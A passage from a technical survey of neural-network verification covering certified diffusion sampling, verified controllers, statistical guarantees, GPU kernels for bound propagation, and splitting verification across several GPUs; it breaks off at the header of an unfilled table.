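Giacomarra and colleagues ran the checks with CROWN in auto_LiRPA because interval propagation gave bounds too wide to be useful. They limited the sampler to six denoising steps to keep the computation for verification manageable. Assuming the usual quadratic formula between the noise levels they give, the factors aₜ should multiply to only about 2 over the six steps. Most of the looseness of interval propagation therefore probably came from the network's layers, not from the scaling between steps.

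The table shows how often routes from the diffusion model met the requirement. Guided sampling uses the gradient search from step 1 without any proof.

| Task | Requirement | Unmodified | Guided | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Keep clear of the walls | 26% | 87% | 100% |
| Crossroad | Stay on the road and turn left | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| Obstacles | Avoid the obstacles and reach the destination | 9% | 56% | 100% |

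In the obstacle task, every training route avoided the obstacles, but only 9% of the unmodified model's routes met the requirement. In the crossroad task, every route produced with guidance alone was acceptable, so the proof added certainty without measurably improving the results.

A single verification call took about 120 minutes for the diffusion models and about 2 minutes for GANs on similar tasks. Giacomarra and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger starting noise and the more complex architecture. Part of that complexity comes from unrolling the model into six copies, which alone could account for a factor of 36 if time grows with the square of the depth. They write that verification time grows exponentially with the model's complexity and the size of the starting noise, but they report times for only one number of steps, and CROWN without splitting takes polynomial time.

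Each enlargement of a box needs another call. Growing one box from a radius of 0.01 to 0.05 takes nine successful calls, or 18 hours at 120 minutes each, though several boxes can grow in parallel. Once certified, the model produced 200 acceptable routes in about 2 seconds, compared with about 60 minutes for guided sampling, which has to run a new search for each route.

A fourth task, flying a drone through a three-dimensional city, worked with a GAN but not with a diffusion model. Its routes have 30 positions, so the starting noise would have 90 numbers, compared with 30 to 34 in the other tasks. The diffusion model would also have needed more than six denoising steps to produce good routes. Even for the two-dimensional tasks, Giacomarra and colleagues shortened the routes and loosened the requirements.

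The certified boxes cover almost none of the original starting noise. The noise consists of 34 numbers, so even a box of radius 0.1 has a probability of less than 10⁻³⁷ under the normal distribution. The method searched for at most five boxes per diffusion model, so the certified sampler may lose much of the original's variety. Each proof also applies to only one starting position of the vehicle.

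Giacomarra and colleagues state that certified samples are at least as likely under the original distribution as guided ones. Their figures support this for GANs but not for diffusion models, whose certified samples were less likely than the guided ones in all three tasks.

### Making the generator smaller

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (August 2026) addresses the same accumulation of relaxation error by replacing the large denoising network. It uses flow matching, a related method in which the network learns how to move a sample from its starting point towards the data. A small fully connected network is enough for this, so the bounds pass through only a few layers.

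A fixed network first reduces the robot's camera image to a short vector. The verifier then places a zonotope around this vector and propagates the zonotope through the small network to bound the robot's actions. Training also penalises wide output sets, so the small network learns to be easy to bound as well as to imitate good actions.

The bounds cover changes to the short vector, not to the camera image. Extending them to the image requires knowing which vectors the fixed network can produce from it.

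### Verifying the controller instead of the generator

Nath and colleagues verify a small network that steers the vehicle along a route, but not the separate generator that produces the route. They treat a route the generator has already produced as a constant. The generator can then have millions of parameters, because the verifier never has to bound it.

The steering network has at most 100 neurons, and in several experiments it has only two hidden layers of eight neurons each. It receives the difference between the vehicle's position and the next points on the route. Nath and colleagues unroll 100 time steps of this network, together with equations for the vehicle's motion, and pass the sequence to auto_LiRPA, which computes a box for each time step that contains every position the vehicle can reach.

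This is far more repetition than the six denoising steps of certified guidance, yet the bounds stay useful. Each copy of the network is tiny, and the controller steers the vehicle back towards the route, which helps keep the range of positions small. Nath and colleagues also bounded a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons. The planner's actual routes stayed within a limited area, but the computed bounds grew without limit.

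Computing the bounds took about two minutes on average for a drone moving in a plane and 36 minutes for a three-dimensional drone model with 12 state variables.

If the boxes avoid all obstacles and end at the destination, and the equations for the vehicle's motion are accurate, then the vehicle is safe for every starting state in a given set and every disturbance up to a given size. This guarantee does not cover the next route that the generator produces.

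Nath and colleagues handle new routes by building a library of verified ones. When the generator proposes a route, the vehicle instead follows the most similar route in the library. If 1% of the generator's routes are close enough to the proposed one, and the verifier can certify all of those, 300 samples give a 95% chance that the library contains a suitable replacement. This estimate assumes no disturbances act on the vehicle.

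In one test, 78.5% of 126 routes from a diffusion planner were safe when the vehicle followed them without feedback, and 94.4% were safe with the steering network. Restricting the vehicle to verified routes raised this to a certified 100%. Testing alone would have needed many runs to find rare failures. In another scenario, a million simulations produced only seven collisions, while the computed boxes overlapped the obstacle. The overlap does not prove that a collision is possible, because the boxes may be too wide, but it prevents the verifier from certifying an unsafe route.

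### Correcting the sample during denoising

A sampler can also enforce a requirement directly, without bounds on the network. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for requirements of the form b(x) ≥ 0, where b might be the distance from a wall, negative inside the wall. After each denoising step, it makes the smallest change to the sample that satisfies a condition on b.

The starting noise usually violates the requirement, so the method cannot demand b ≥ 0 from the beginning. In its basic form, it requires b to rise at a rate of at least

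ε(γ − b),

where γ is a small safety margin and ε is a chosen speed (not a perturbation radius here). The gap between b and γ then shrinks exponentially. Suppose a point starts 1 unit inside a wall, the margin is 0.06, and ε times the total denoising time is 3. The gap shrinks from 1.06 to at most 0.053, so the point ends at least 0.007 outside the wall.

The guarantee does not depend on the size of the network, and it holds under random sampling noise because the correction comes after each draw. In a maze task, the uncorrected sampler violated the requirements, while all versions of SafeDiffuser met them. Solving the optimisation problem exactly increased the time per denoising step from 0.006 to 0.106 seconds, but using a formula for the most important constraints reduced it to 0.007 seconds.

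However, some safe routes were not useful because points got stuck on the edge of an obstacle, far from the previous point on the route. This problem occurred in every maze run with the basic method. Two variants that relax the condition during the early steps reduced the share of affected runs to between 36% and 48%.

The guarantee covers only the points on the route, so a separate controller has to keep the vehicle safe between them. It also needs the requirement expressed as a differentiable formula, which is easy to write for a wall but not for the content of an image. Xiao and colleagues add that their estimate of how the sample changes during denoising may contain errors.

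### Statistical guarantees

Sampling can replace part of bound propagation. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) estimates a network's intermediate bounds by running it on random inputs from the allowed set. CROWN then uses these estimated bounds for its relaxations. On image classifiers, this method certified perturbation radii up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case methods, with at least 99% confidence.

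In an unrolled sampler, observed ranges would not widen artificially from one denoising step to the next, and the verifier would not need a backward pass for every intermediate layer. However, Marzari and colleagues did not test diffusion models, and their method is not strictly sound because a rare input may produce values outside the ranges observed in the samples.

For models that turn text into images, *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) does not use bounds. It estimates how often a small random change to the prompt, such as "daog" for "dog", affects the images. It generates images from the original and the changed prompt, then uses CLIP, a network that compares images with text, to score how well each image matches the original prompt. If a statistical test finds no drop in the scores, the change counts as harmless.

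Testing enough random changes can show, with a chosen confidence, that at least a given share of such changes is harmless. If 29 random changes in a row are harmless, the share is at least 90% with 95% confidence. Showing a share of 99.9% with the same confidence takes 2,995 in a row. These numbers do not depend on the size of the network, but each change requires several images. Zhang and colleagues reduce the work by stopping each test as soon as the result is clear.

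If the test uses too few images, it can miss a real drop and wrongly classify the change as harmless. CLIP may also miss differences that matter to a person. Even a correct result applies only to random changes of the kind that Zhang and colleagues generate. If 90% of these are harmless, up to 10% can still spoil the image, and a user who deliberately looks for a harmful one may find it quickly.

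## Making verification fit and run fast on one GPU

Many verifiers run on PyTorch, whose GPU code was written for training and inference. Bound propagation uses the same matrix multiplications, but it also needs other operations that this code runs slowly. *Faith* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) notes that verifying a transformer usually takes seconds, while ordinary inference takes milliseconds.

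### Where the time goes

A kernel is a program that a GPU runs in thousands of threads at once. The threads read their data from global memory, the GPU's main memory, and can keep it in two smaller, much faster places: shared memory, which a group of threads can access together, and registers, which belong to a single thread. A large matrix multiplication uses each number many times after loading it, so it spends most of its time on arithmetic. An operation that uses each number only once spends most of its time waiting for data from global memory.

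Verification has many operations of this second type. To propagate bounds through a linear layer, a PyTorch verifier splits the weights W by sign into W⁺ and W⁻. Each is as large as W, but about half its entries are zeros. A standard kernel reads both in full and reads the input bounds twice, once for the lower output bounds and once for the upper.

Linear bounds add more memory traffic because every neuron has a vector of coefficients. To find a neuron's range, the verifier sums the absolute values of its coefficients, which is a reduction (many numbers to one). It then chooses a relaxation and multiplies the vector by the relaxation's slope, which is a broadcast (one number to many). Both operations do very little arithmetic for each number they read.

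The reduction also prevents a verifier from fusing ReLU with matrix multiplication, as inference kernels commonly do by applying ReLU to each result before writing it to global memory. The verifier can't relax a ReLU until it has the neuron's complete coefficient vector, and different groups of threads may have computed different parts of it.

Feng and colleagues profiled the 2020 verifier of Shi and colleagues and found that multiplying two perturbed quantities took about 45% of the time. The activation function tanh took more than 20%, although such functions add little time to an ordinary run of the network. Judging by the reported speed-ups, code from TVM and Ansor, two compilers that generate kernels automatically, was six to seven times slower than PyTorch on short film-review sentences.

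### Faith

Faith speeds up the 2020 verifier without changing the bounds it computes. Faith's kernel for linear layers loads the weight matrix W once, and each thread checks the sign of a weight after loading it into a register. The kernel computes both the lower and upper output bounds, so it loads the input bounds only once.

Faith performs each reduction with a warp, a group of 32 threads. Each thread adds up every 32nd coefficient, and the threads then combine their subtotals in five steps, passing them directly between registers. A vector of 768 coefficients takes 24 + 5 = 29 steps, compared with 768 for a single thread.

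For activation functions, the kernel copies a neuron's coefficients into shared memory, computes the range, and rescales the copy, so it reads global memory once instead of twice. All threads in a warp work on the same neuron and therefore use the same case of the relaxation, which avoids making some threads wait while others execute a different case.

The best way to divide the work depends on the GPU. Faith first discards any version of a kernel that needs more registers or shared memory than the GPU has. A trained model predicts the speed of the rest, and Faith then times those predicted to be fastest.

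Feng and colleagues tested Faith on transformers with one to six blocks, four heads and token vectors of 128 numbers. It was 2.1 to 3.4 times as fast as PyTorch, averaging 2.6 times. On an A100 GPU, Faith cut the time per film-review sentence from 9.1 to 4 seconds with one block and from 37 to 15.4 seconds with six.

Individual operations sped up much more, by 141 times for ReLU, 138 times for tanh and 26.5 times for products of perturbed quantities. But these operations took only about 70% of the original time, so even removing them would have made the verifier just 3.3 times as fast. Matrix multiplication sped up by about 5 times, and by less on longer sentences, where the GPU was already busy.

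Faith reduces how often the GPU reads the coefficients, but it still has to store them between layers. It therefore doesn't help when a coefficient matrix is too large to fit in GPU memory.

### Fused attention

Inference software saves memory with fused attention. The kernel takes a few queries and keys at a time, computes their scores in fast memory, updates a running softmax sum and a running weighted sum of the values, and discards the scores, so the full score matrix never reaches global memory. If a score is used again in training, the kernel recomputes it from the query and key, which takes 64 multiplications for each score in the 197-token vision transformer.

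This doesn't carry over directly to verification. The verifier needs lower and upper bounds on every score before it can relax softmax, and every backward pass from a later layer uses them again. Recomputing a bound means repeating a backward pass to the input, which in the second block involves a row of 151,296 coefficients instead of 64 multiplications.

Discarding the score bounds would also save little. They take up only 3.7 MB per block, while the coefficient matrix used to compute them takes up 282 GB for each side of the bound.

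The planes that relax the query-key products are better candidates for recomputation. One block has about 30 million such products, and storing two slopes and a constant for both planes of each product would take 715 MB. With fixed McCormick planes, all these numbers can be computed directly from the bounds on the query and key entries, which take up 2.4 MB. A fused kernel could load a few of these bounds, rebuild the planes in registers, apply them to the coefficients and discard them. This design is inferred from the formulas and has not been tested. It would only partly work for adjustable planes, because the verifier has to store the parameters it is optimising.

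### Processing fewer rows at a time

Müller and colleagues built GPUPoly around the fact that a backward step through a linear layer is a matrix multiplication. The rows of the coefficient matrix don't affect each other, so the GPU can process many of them in parallel.

For convolutional layers, GPUPoly stores the coefficients of each neuron's dependence set as a small dense block. The earlier CPU version stored an index with every coefficient, which saves memory but does not suit a GPU. At a residual connection, GPUPoly carries the coefficients through both branches separately and adds them where the branches meet.

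If the matrix doesn't fit in memory, GPUPoly processes its rows in chunks. This changes neither the bounds nor the amount of arithmetic. By calculation, bounding the scores of blocks 2 to 12 in the vision transformer takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations in the linear layers alone. A GPU that performs 50 trillion operations per second would need almost an hour for one image. Optimising the slopes would repeat this work at every iteration.

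Removing the rows of stable ReLUs saves arithmetic as well as memory. GPUPoly copies the remaining rows into a smaller matrix. During the backward pass, it recomputes the neurons' ranges and drops a row as soon as its neuron turns out to be stable. The extra checks take negligible time.

How much time this saves depends heavily on the network's training. The table shows results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

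| Network | Neurons | Training | Radius | Correctly classified | Proved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | On attacked images | 1/500 | 823 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | For provable robustness | 8/255 | 372 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | For provable robustness | 8/255 | 356 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

The two ResNet18 networks have the same architecture, but their median verification times differ by a factor of more than 20,000, even though the faster one was verified for a much larger radius. Training for provable robustness leaves few unstable neurons, so GPUPoly can drop most rows early. This training also makes the network less accurate. The faster ResNet18 classified 37% of the images correctly, compared with 82% for the other. On a few images, early dropping failed and verification took orders of magnitude longer, which the medians don't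 show.

Moving from a 14-core CPU to a GPU also cut the median verification time from 271 seconds to 0.27 seconds on a normally trained network with 88,000 neurons.

### Giving up tightness or time

Interval bounds for the inner layers save the most memory. CROWN-IBP uses them, but it proved none of the 1,591 properties tested on two residual networks that Müller and colleagues trained on adversarial examples, while GPUPoly proved 1,299. On the network where verification was slower, CROWN-IBP took 60 seconds per image and GPUPoly took 397.

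Sharing slopes between bounded quantities is a milder compromise. If a verifier optimises one slope for each of the 605,184 neurons in the fully connected part of the vision transformer's first block, storing a separate set of slopes for every score in the third block would take 1.1 TB, whereas one shared set takes 2.4 MB.

The bounds stay sound but may become looser. Take the earlier example with y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and consider two margins:

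F = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂) − x₁
G = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂) − 2x₁.

With slope α for both neurons, the lower bounds are −|2α − 1| for F and −|2α − 2| for G. Setting α = ½ for F and α = 1 for G gives the true minimum of 0 for both. If F and G must share a slope, the best compromise is α = ¾, which gives −½ for both. A property that requires both margins to exceed −¼ can therefore be proved with separate slopes but not with a shared one.

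Recomputation saves memory without loosening the bounds, but it takes more time. During the slope search, a verifier could keep the coefficient matrix at every third or fourth block and rebuild the others when it computes the gradient. For the vision transformer's last block, this would roughly halve the 3.1 TB needed for the full matrices, but the verifier would have to run most of the backward pass twice. The search could also process the rows in chunks.

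*BERN-NN-IBF* (Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues) uses recomputation in a verifier that bounds neurons with polynomials instead of linear functions. For a polynomial with ten inputs and degree 8 in each, a full table of coefficients has 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, entries and takes up 14 GB. The method instead stores nine numbers for each input in each term, so a polynomial with 1,000 terms needs 90,000 numbers, or 0.36 MB.

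The kernel finds the polynomial's bounds by computing the entries of the full table and keeping only running results. This saves memory, but the number of entries still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If all inputs are positive, two entries are enough. The tests used small, fully connected networks, some with only two inputs.

### Many subproblems at once

Branch and bound suits a GPU because all subproblems share the same network. The verifier can stack their bounds and coefficients into larger tensors, so it can reuse each weight it loads across the whole batch.

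To save time, verifiers usually compute the intermediate bounds once for the original problem, reuse them in every subproblem, and run new backward passes only from the output. β-CROWN could also tighten these bounds after each split, but Zhou and colleagues consider this too slow in practice. On a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, recomputing all the bounds could take 10 seconds per subproblem. The reused bounds remain sound but are looser than necessary, so the verifier needs more splits.

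Clip-and-Verify, which Zhou and colleagues added to α,β-CROWN in 2025, updates the intermediate bounds without new backward passes. It combines the linear bounds from the first pass with constraints that branch and bound already produces. For example, if a subproblem assumes v ≥ 0, the linear upper bound on v must also be at least 0, which restricts the input. When the verifier splits the input box instead, it can use the linear lower bound on the output. The property is proved wherever this bound is positive, so only the rest of the box needs more work.

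Suppose inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, a split implies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and the stored lower bound on a neuron is x₁ + 2x₂. The bound's minimum over the original box is −3. Clip-and-Verify can tighten this minimum in two ways.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the box. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ must be at least 0, and by the same reasoning x₂ must also be at least 0. Over the smaller box, the neuron's lower bound is 0. The verifier shrinks the box once and then updates every neuron's bounds, which took 0.3 seconds instead of 10 on the network above. Some constraints don't shrink the box. For example, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 excludes half of the original box, but each input can still take any value from −1 to 1.

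Complete clipping uses the constraint directly, with a multiplier β as in β-CROWN. It subtracts β(x₁ + x₂ − 1) from the neuron's lower bound. Minimising the result over the original box gives

β − |1 − β| − |2 − β|, for any β ≥ 0.

The bound is highest at β = 2, where it equals 1, the true minimum under the constraint. As a function of β, the bound consists of straight segments that meet where a coefficient becomes zero, here at β = 1 and β = 2. The algorithm sorts these points and finds the one that gives the highest bound, without a gradient search. If there are several constraints, it optimises one multiplier at a time.

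Zhou and colleagues found that one round of this procedure took 0.0028 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten iterations. The two had similar average errors.

Complete clipping needs fewer subproblems than relaxed clipping but spends more time on each. The table shows total results on three competition benchmarks. Relaxed clipping here also changes the order of steps so that the verifier clips each box after splitting it.

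| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of controllers | 142 million, 115 s | 66 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Networks in computer systems | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

On the first benchmark, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only 27%. On the third, it halved the number of subproblems, but verification took 80% longer than without clipping. The number of verified properties rose by one on the collision-avoidance benchmark and stayed the same on the others.

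Complete clipping was more useful on hard control problems. For a drone moving in a plane, α,β-CROWN without clipping reached the three-day time limit. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping. With complete clipping it finished in 22 hours, processing 1.1 billion subproblems at about 14,000 per second. For a larger set of starting states, it finished only with complete clipping.

On the competition's vision transformers, clipping cut the average time per verified property from 22 to 11 seconds but raised the verified share only from 59% to 61%. The remaining properties have no known counterexample, so many of them may be true. Clipping does not change the relaxations of softmax and products, so those relaxations may be what limits the bounds, although the experiment did not test this.

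Clipping also uses memory to store the linear functions. For the second block of a competition transformer with 16 patches, the functions for the scores take up about 9 MB per side. For the second block of the 197-token vision transformer, they would take up 282 GB per side, because the verifier could no longer discard each chunk of rows after computing its bounds.

### GEAR and the limits of batching

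*GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same techniques to general optimisation problems, where the task is to minimise a nonlinear function under constraints. It allows a direct comparison between batched bound propagation and conventional solvers, though it is not a network verifier.

Those solvers typically solve a linear program for each box, and that program can include all four McCormick planes of every product. GEAR's backward pass uses one plane at a time, so its bound on each box is usually looser, but a GPU can bound thousands of boxes at once. To tighten the bound, GEAR chooses the plane that gives the best value on the current box.

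With a limit of 180 seconds per problem, GEAR solved 421 of 505 problems on one RTX 5090 GPU. Gurobi solved 401 on an eight-core processor. GEAR also solved 16 problems that none of the six conventional solvers in the comparison could. All 16 contained exponential, logarithmic or trigonometric functions. GEAR was much slower on easy problems because it takes a few seconds to start.

Large batches account for only part of this result, because GEAR solved 293 of the 421 problems without branching and runs some of its components on the CPU. GEAR solved no problem with more than 1,000 variables. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs, so these results do not show that splitting the input would work for image classifiers.

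### Compilers and other chips

Faith and GPUPoly both required handwritten verification kernels. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) presents Neuton, a compiler that produces the tensor code automatically. A developer describes how to bound a single neuron, and Neuton turns this description into operations on whole layers. It stores coefficients in blocks that match the network's layers and saves space where most entries in a block share a value, even a nonzero one.

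Neuton compiled eight verification methods, four of which had never run before, and ran them on 32 networks. Because it only matched the speed of hand-optimised libraries, its main benefit is that developers can test new relaxations without writing GPU code.

The speed-ups on GPUs may not carry over to other accelerators. TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, are designed mainly for large matrix multiplications. They should handle dense backward steps well but may help less with the reductions and broadcasts that took up so much time in the transformer verifier before Faith. This expectation is based on the chips' design, not on measurements.

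## Splitting verification across several GPUs

A second GPU doubles the memory a verifier can use only if the verifier can split the data that fills the memory between the two GPUs. Branch and bound can divide the work by subproblem. Three other methods, taken from the training of large networks, either split a tensor so that each GPU stores only part of it (sharding) or give each GPU different layers.

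| Division | Each GPU holds | GPUs exchange | What stays undivided |
|---|---|---|---|
| By subproblem | Some of the subproblems | Results and waiting subproblems | The weights, and all the data for any one subproblem |
| By layer (pipeline parallelism) | A few consecutive layers | Coefficient matrices or weights | The coefficient matrix at the current layer |
| By matrix (tensor parallelism) | Part of every weight and coefficient matrix | Partial sums of coefficients | The input batch |
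| By stored weights (fully sharded data parallelism, FSDP) | Part of every weight matrix | Weights, before each layer | Coefficient matrices, slopes and intermediate bounds |

### Dividing the subproblems

The subproblems in branch and bound do not depend on each other, so several machines can bound them without exchanging data until they finish. The hard part is keeping every machine busy. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which splitting on one ReLU leaves subproblems that take 10 and 300 seconds, while splitting on another leaves two that take 150 and 160. The total is 310 seconds either way, but two workers need 300 seconds with the uneven split and 160 with the even one.

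The Split-and-Conquer algorithm runs in Marabou, a complete verifier for CPUs. The algorithm gives each subproblem a time budget. If the budget runs out, it splits the subproblem into N smaller ones, each with a larger budget. In most tests, N was 4 and the budget grew by half each time.

An attempt that times out proves nothing. If the property is true, fewer than 1/N of all attempts time out, because t timeouts create Nt new subproblems to attempt, in addition to at least one initial attempt. The share of time wasted can be higher, since a failed attempt always uses its whole budget and a successful one may finish early.

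To find even splits, Wu and colleagues look at the range of each ReLU's input v. If it runs from l to u, they compute (l + u)/(u − l), which is 0 when the range extends equally far on both sides of zero. A range from −1 to 9 gives 0.8, and splitting on that ReLU would leave most of the range, and probably most of the difficulty, in the case v ≥ 0. The algorithm picks a ReLU with a ratio close to 0 from among the earliest undecided ones.

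The choice of split can matter more than the number of processors. On digit classifiers with 784 inputs, a verifier running on one core without Split-and-Conquer proved 140 properties. With eight cores, it proved only 78 when it split the input box, but 181 when it split on ReLUs. Splitting the range of one pixel out of 784 hardly simplifies the problem, so most of the extra work was wasted.

The method scales much further when networks have few inputs. Wu and colleagues ran five hard problems from an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, whose networks have five inputs and 300 ReLUs, on up to 1,000 cloud workers. The running time fell steadily up to more than 100 workers and levelled off only once it was down to a few minutes. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) kept the method and added a mode in which every worker attempts the whole problem with a different random seed, which saves time only if one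 of the seeds happens to lead to a fast solution.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He et al., 2026) distributes branch and bound over four H100 GPUs. The property it verifies allows an attacker to change a few pixels by any amount. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 × 10¹² possible sets of five pixels, so each subproblem has to cover many sets. A FocusBranch subproblem specifies a group of pixels and how many changed pixels may lie outside it.

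They also ran their verifier, FocusBranch, and an older one, CoVerD+top-t-GP, on one GPU with all parallel processing turned off. The older verifier bounds subproblems one at a time on each GPU, so its results come closest to isolating the effect of adding GPUs. For five or six changed pixels, on eleven networks and with a limit of 30 minutes per image, it proved 350 properties on one GPU and 506 on four. FocusBranch proved 425 on one GPU and 1,008 on four, but its four-GPU version also bounded subproblems in batches.

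Part of FocusBranch's advantage comes from better splitting. On four fully connected networks, it proved 268 properties on one GPU without batching, while the older verifier proved 201 on four GPUs. These counts vary somewhat between runs because both tools choose splits based on measured running times. When Deng and colleagues repeated one single-GPU test, the number of properties proved fell from 18 to 12 for the older verifier and rose from 15 to 18 for FocusBranch.

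This kind of division requires every GPU to hold the whole network and have enough memory for at least one subproblem. It therefore doesn't help with the 197-token vision transformer, where a single coefficient matrix takes up 282 GB before the first split. The verifier also has to bound the original problem before it has any subproblems to distribute.

### Why the backward pass fits pipelining badly

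Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers. In training, a batch moves through the GPUs in small groups of examples, so one GPU can run the early layers on one group while another runs the later layers on the previous group.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin rejected storing the layers on separate GPUs for verification. A backward pass has to cross all the layers, and they argue that the GPUs would need to send each other full weight matrices at every step, which would outweigh the benefit of splitting the layers.

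This argument leaves out the option of keeping each GPU's weights in place and passing on the coefficient matrix instead. In a fully connected network, that makes little difference when the verifier bounds a whole layer, because the coefficient matrix is then as large as a weight matrix. In a transformer, it requires moving far more data. One block of the vision transformer has 28 MB of weights, while the coefficient matrix for its attention scores takes up 282 GB for each side of the bound, about 10,000 times as much.

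The recursive method for intermediate bounds also spreads the work unevenly. Bounding the scores of blocks 2 to 12 takes 66 block crossings, and every pass ends at the input, so the early blocks get the most traffic. With three blocks on each of four GPUs, the numbers of crossings are:

| Blocks on the GPU | Crossings |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 30 |
| 4 to 6 | 21 |
| 7 to 9 | 12 |
| 10 to 12 | 3 |

Even with perfect overlap, the verifier must wait for the GPU that handles 30 of the 66 crossings, so four GPUs are at most 2.2 times as fast as one. Giving that GPU fewer blocks would balance the total work, but the GPUs with later blocks would still sit idle at first unless they had other images to work on, because a pass from block 8 cannot start until the verifier has relaxed blocks 1 to 7.

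### Splitting every matrix

Tensor parallelism divides each matrix multiplication among GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin group the linear layers into pairs. Each GPU stores the weights that produce some of the first layer's outputs, along with the second-layer weights that multiply those outputs. It can then carry coefficients back through both layers using only its own weights. The result covers only its share of the neurons, so the GPUs add up their partial coefficients in an operation called AllReduce, which gives each GPU the total.

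The earlier two-neuron example shows why the GPUs must add coefficients before computing bounds. Let one GPU store y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and the other y₂ = x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and let z = y₁ + y₂. The GPUs find the coefficients (1, 1) and (1, −1) for (x₁, x₂), which sum to (2, 0). So z = 2x₁, and its exact range is [−2, 2]. If each GPU converted its part to an interval before adding, the result would be the looser range [−4, 4].

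Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested memory use on their network with 262,144 hidden neurons, which needed a peak of 26,826 MB on one GPU. With tensor parallelism across two GPUs, each needed 13,513 MB, slightly more than half. The excess comes from data that both GPUs store in full, such as the input batch and communication buffers.

Depth causes a problem that this network is too shallow to show. If there is a ReLU between the two layers of a pair, the verifier needs intermediate bounds on its input. Computing them with CROWN would take a separate backward pass with communication at every step, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval propagation for these neurons instead. They compared the resulting bounds on the network's outputs with those from a single GPU, for layers of 256 neurons and a perturbation radius of 0.02:

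| Network | Sharded pairs | Largest change in a lower bound | Largest change in an upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, built in PyTorch | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Two layers, from the competition | 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Four layers, built in PyTorch | 2 | 2.51 | 2.49 |
| Four layers, from the competition | 2 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| Six layers, from the competition | 3 | 792 | 750 |

All the changes made the bounds looser, so the method stayed sound, but a lower bound that drops by 792 is very unlikely to prove anything. The loss grows quickly because each interval bound loosens the relaxations that later bounds depend on. With a single pair there is almost no loss. A ReLU inside that pair would not change this, because its input is a linear function of the input box, and interval propagation is as tight as CROWN for such functions. The remaining differences of about 10⁻⁸ are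 rounding errors, since the GPUs add numbers in a different order.

The loss of tightness therefore comes from the interval bounds, not from splitting the matrices. Vorobyov and Ilyushin think a hybrid method could recover most of the tightness by running CROWN passes across the pairs with carefully timed communication, but they did not build one.

### Splitting only the stored weights

FSDP divides only the storage of the weights and leaves the computation unchanged. Each GPU keeps a share of every weight matrix. Just before computing a layer, the GPUs exchange their shares in an operation called AllGather, so that each has the full matrix. They discard the full matrix as soon as the layer is done. Implementing FSDP in auto_LiRPA took about 100 lines of code, compared with about 500 for tensor parallelism.

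Every GPU performs the same arithmetic as a single GPU would, in the same order. In eight tests with interval propagation and CROWN, the bounds were bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU.

The saving in memory follows from the earlier estimate that a single GPU stores h²(d + C) numbers at the peak, for d layers of width h and C coefficient matrices in memory at once. With P GPUs, each one stores d/P matrices' worth of weight shares, one full weight matrix for the current layer, and all C coefficient matrices. This makes

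h²(d/P + 1 + C).

Sharding saves h²(d − d/P − 1) numbers, whatever the value of C. On two GPUs, a network with two layers would save nothing, because the assembled matrix takes as much memory as sharding frees. With four layers the saving is h² numbers, and with eight it is 3h².

Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured larger savings than this. The predicted percentages below assume that C is between 1 and 4.

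| Width and layers | Peak on one GPU | Peak per GPU with FSDP | Measured saving | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096, four layers | 3,800 MB | 2,527 MB | 1,273 MB (34%) | 67 MB (12.5–20%) |
| 8,192, four layers | 14,759 MB | 9,782 MB | 4,977 MB (34%) | 268 MB (12.5–20%) |
| 4,096, eight layers | 16,726 MB | 10,232 MB | 6,494 MB (39%) | 201 MB (25–33%) |

The measured savings in megabytes are roughly 20 to 30 times as large as predicted, though the model appears to underestimate them only somewhat in percentage terms. Sharding cannot account for savings this large. The weights of the network in the first row take up about 270 MB, so removing them all from the GPU would save less than a quarter of the 1,273 MB.

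Most of the saving must come from something else. Before the verifier computed any bounds, this network took up 2,272 MB on one GPU and 417 MB with FSDP. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the difference mainly to auto_LiRPA's graph-building buffers, which the FSDP version avoids. If so, better memory management might give much of the same saving on a single GPU without sharding, though they did not test this.

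Under the same model, each additional GPU saves less memory than the one before, because every GPU stores all the coefficient matrices. With eight layers and C = 2, peak memory per GPU would fall to 70% of the original on two GPUs, 50% on four and 40% on eight, and could never go below 30%. For networks of width 1,024 or less, the measured savings were already negligible on two GPUs.

Transformers gain even less, because the vision transformer's 340 MB of weights are about 0.1% the size of one coefficient matrix for its attention scores.

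### What happened in branch and bound

Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that FSDP saved no memory in branch and bound on the small fully connected network with six layers of 256 neurons. FSDP splits the network's 1.5 MB of weights between the two GPUs, but each GPU still holds all the slopes, which they put at about 1.5 GB.

| Subproblems per batch | Peak on one GPU | Peak per GPU with FSDP |
|---|---|---|
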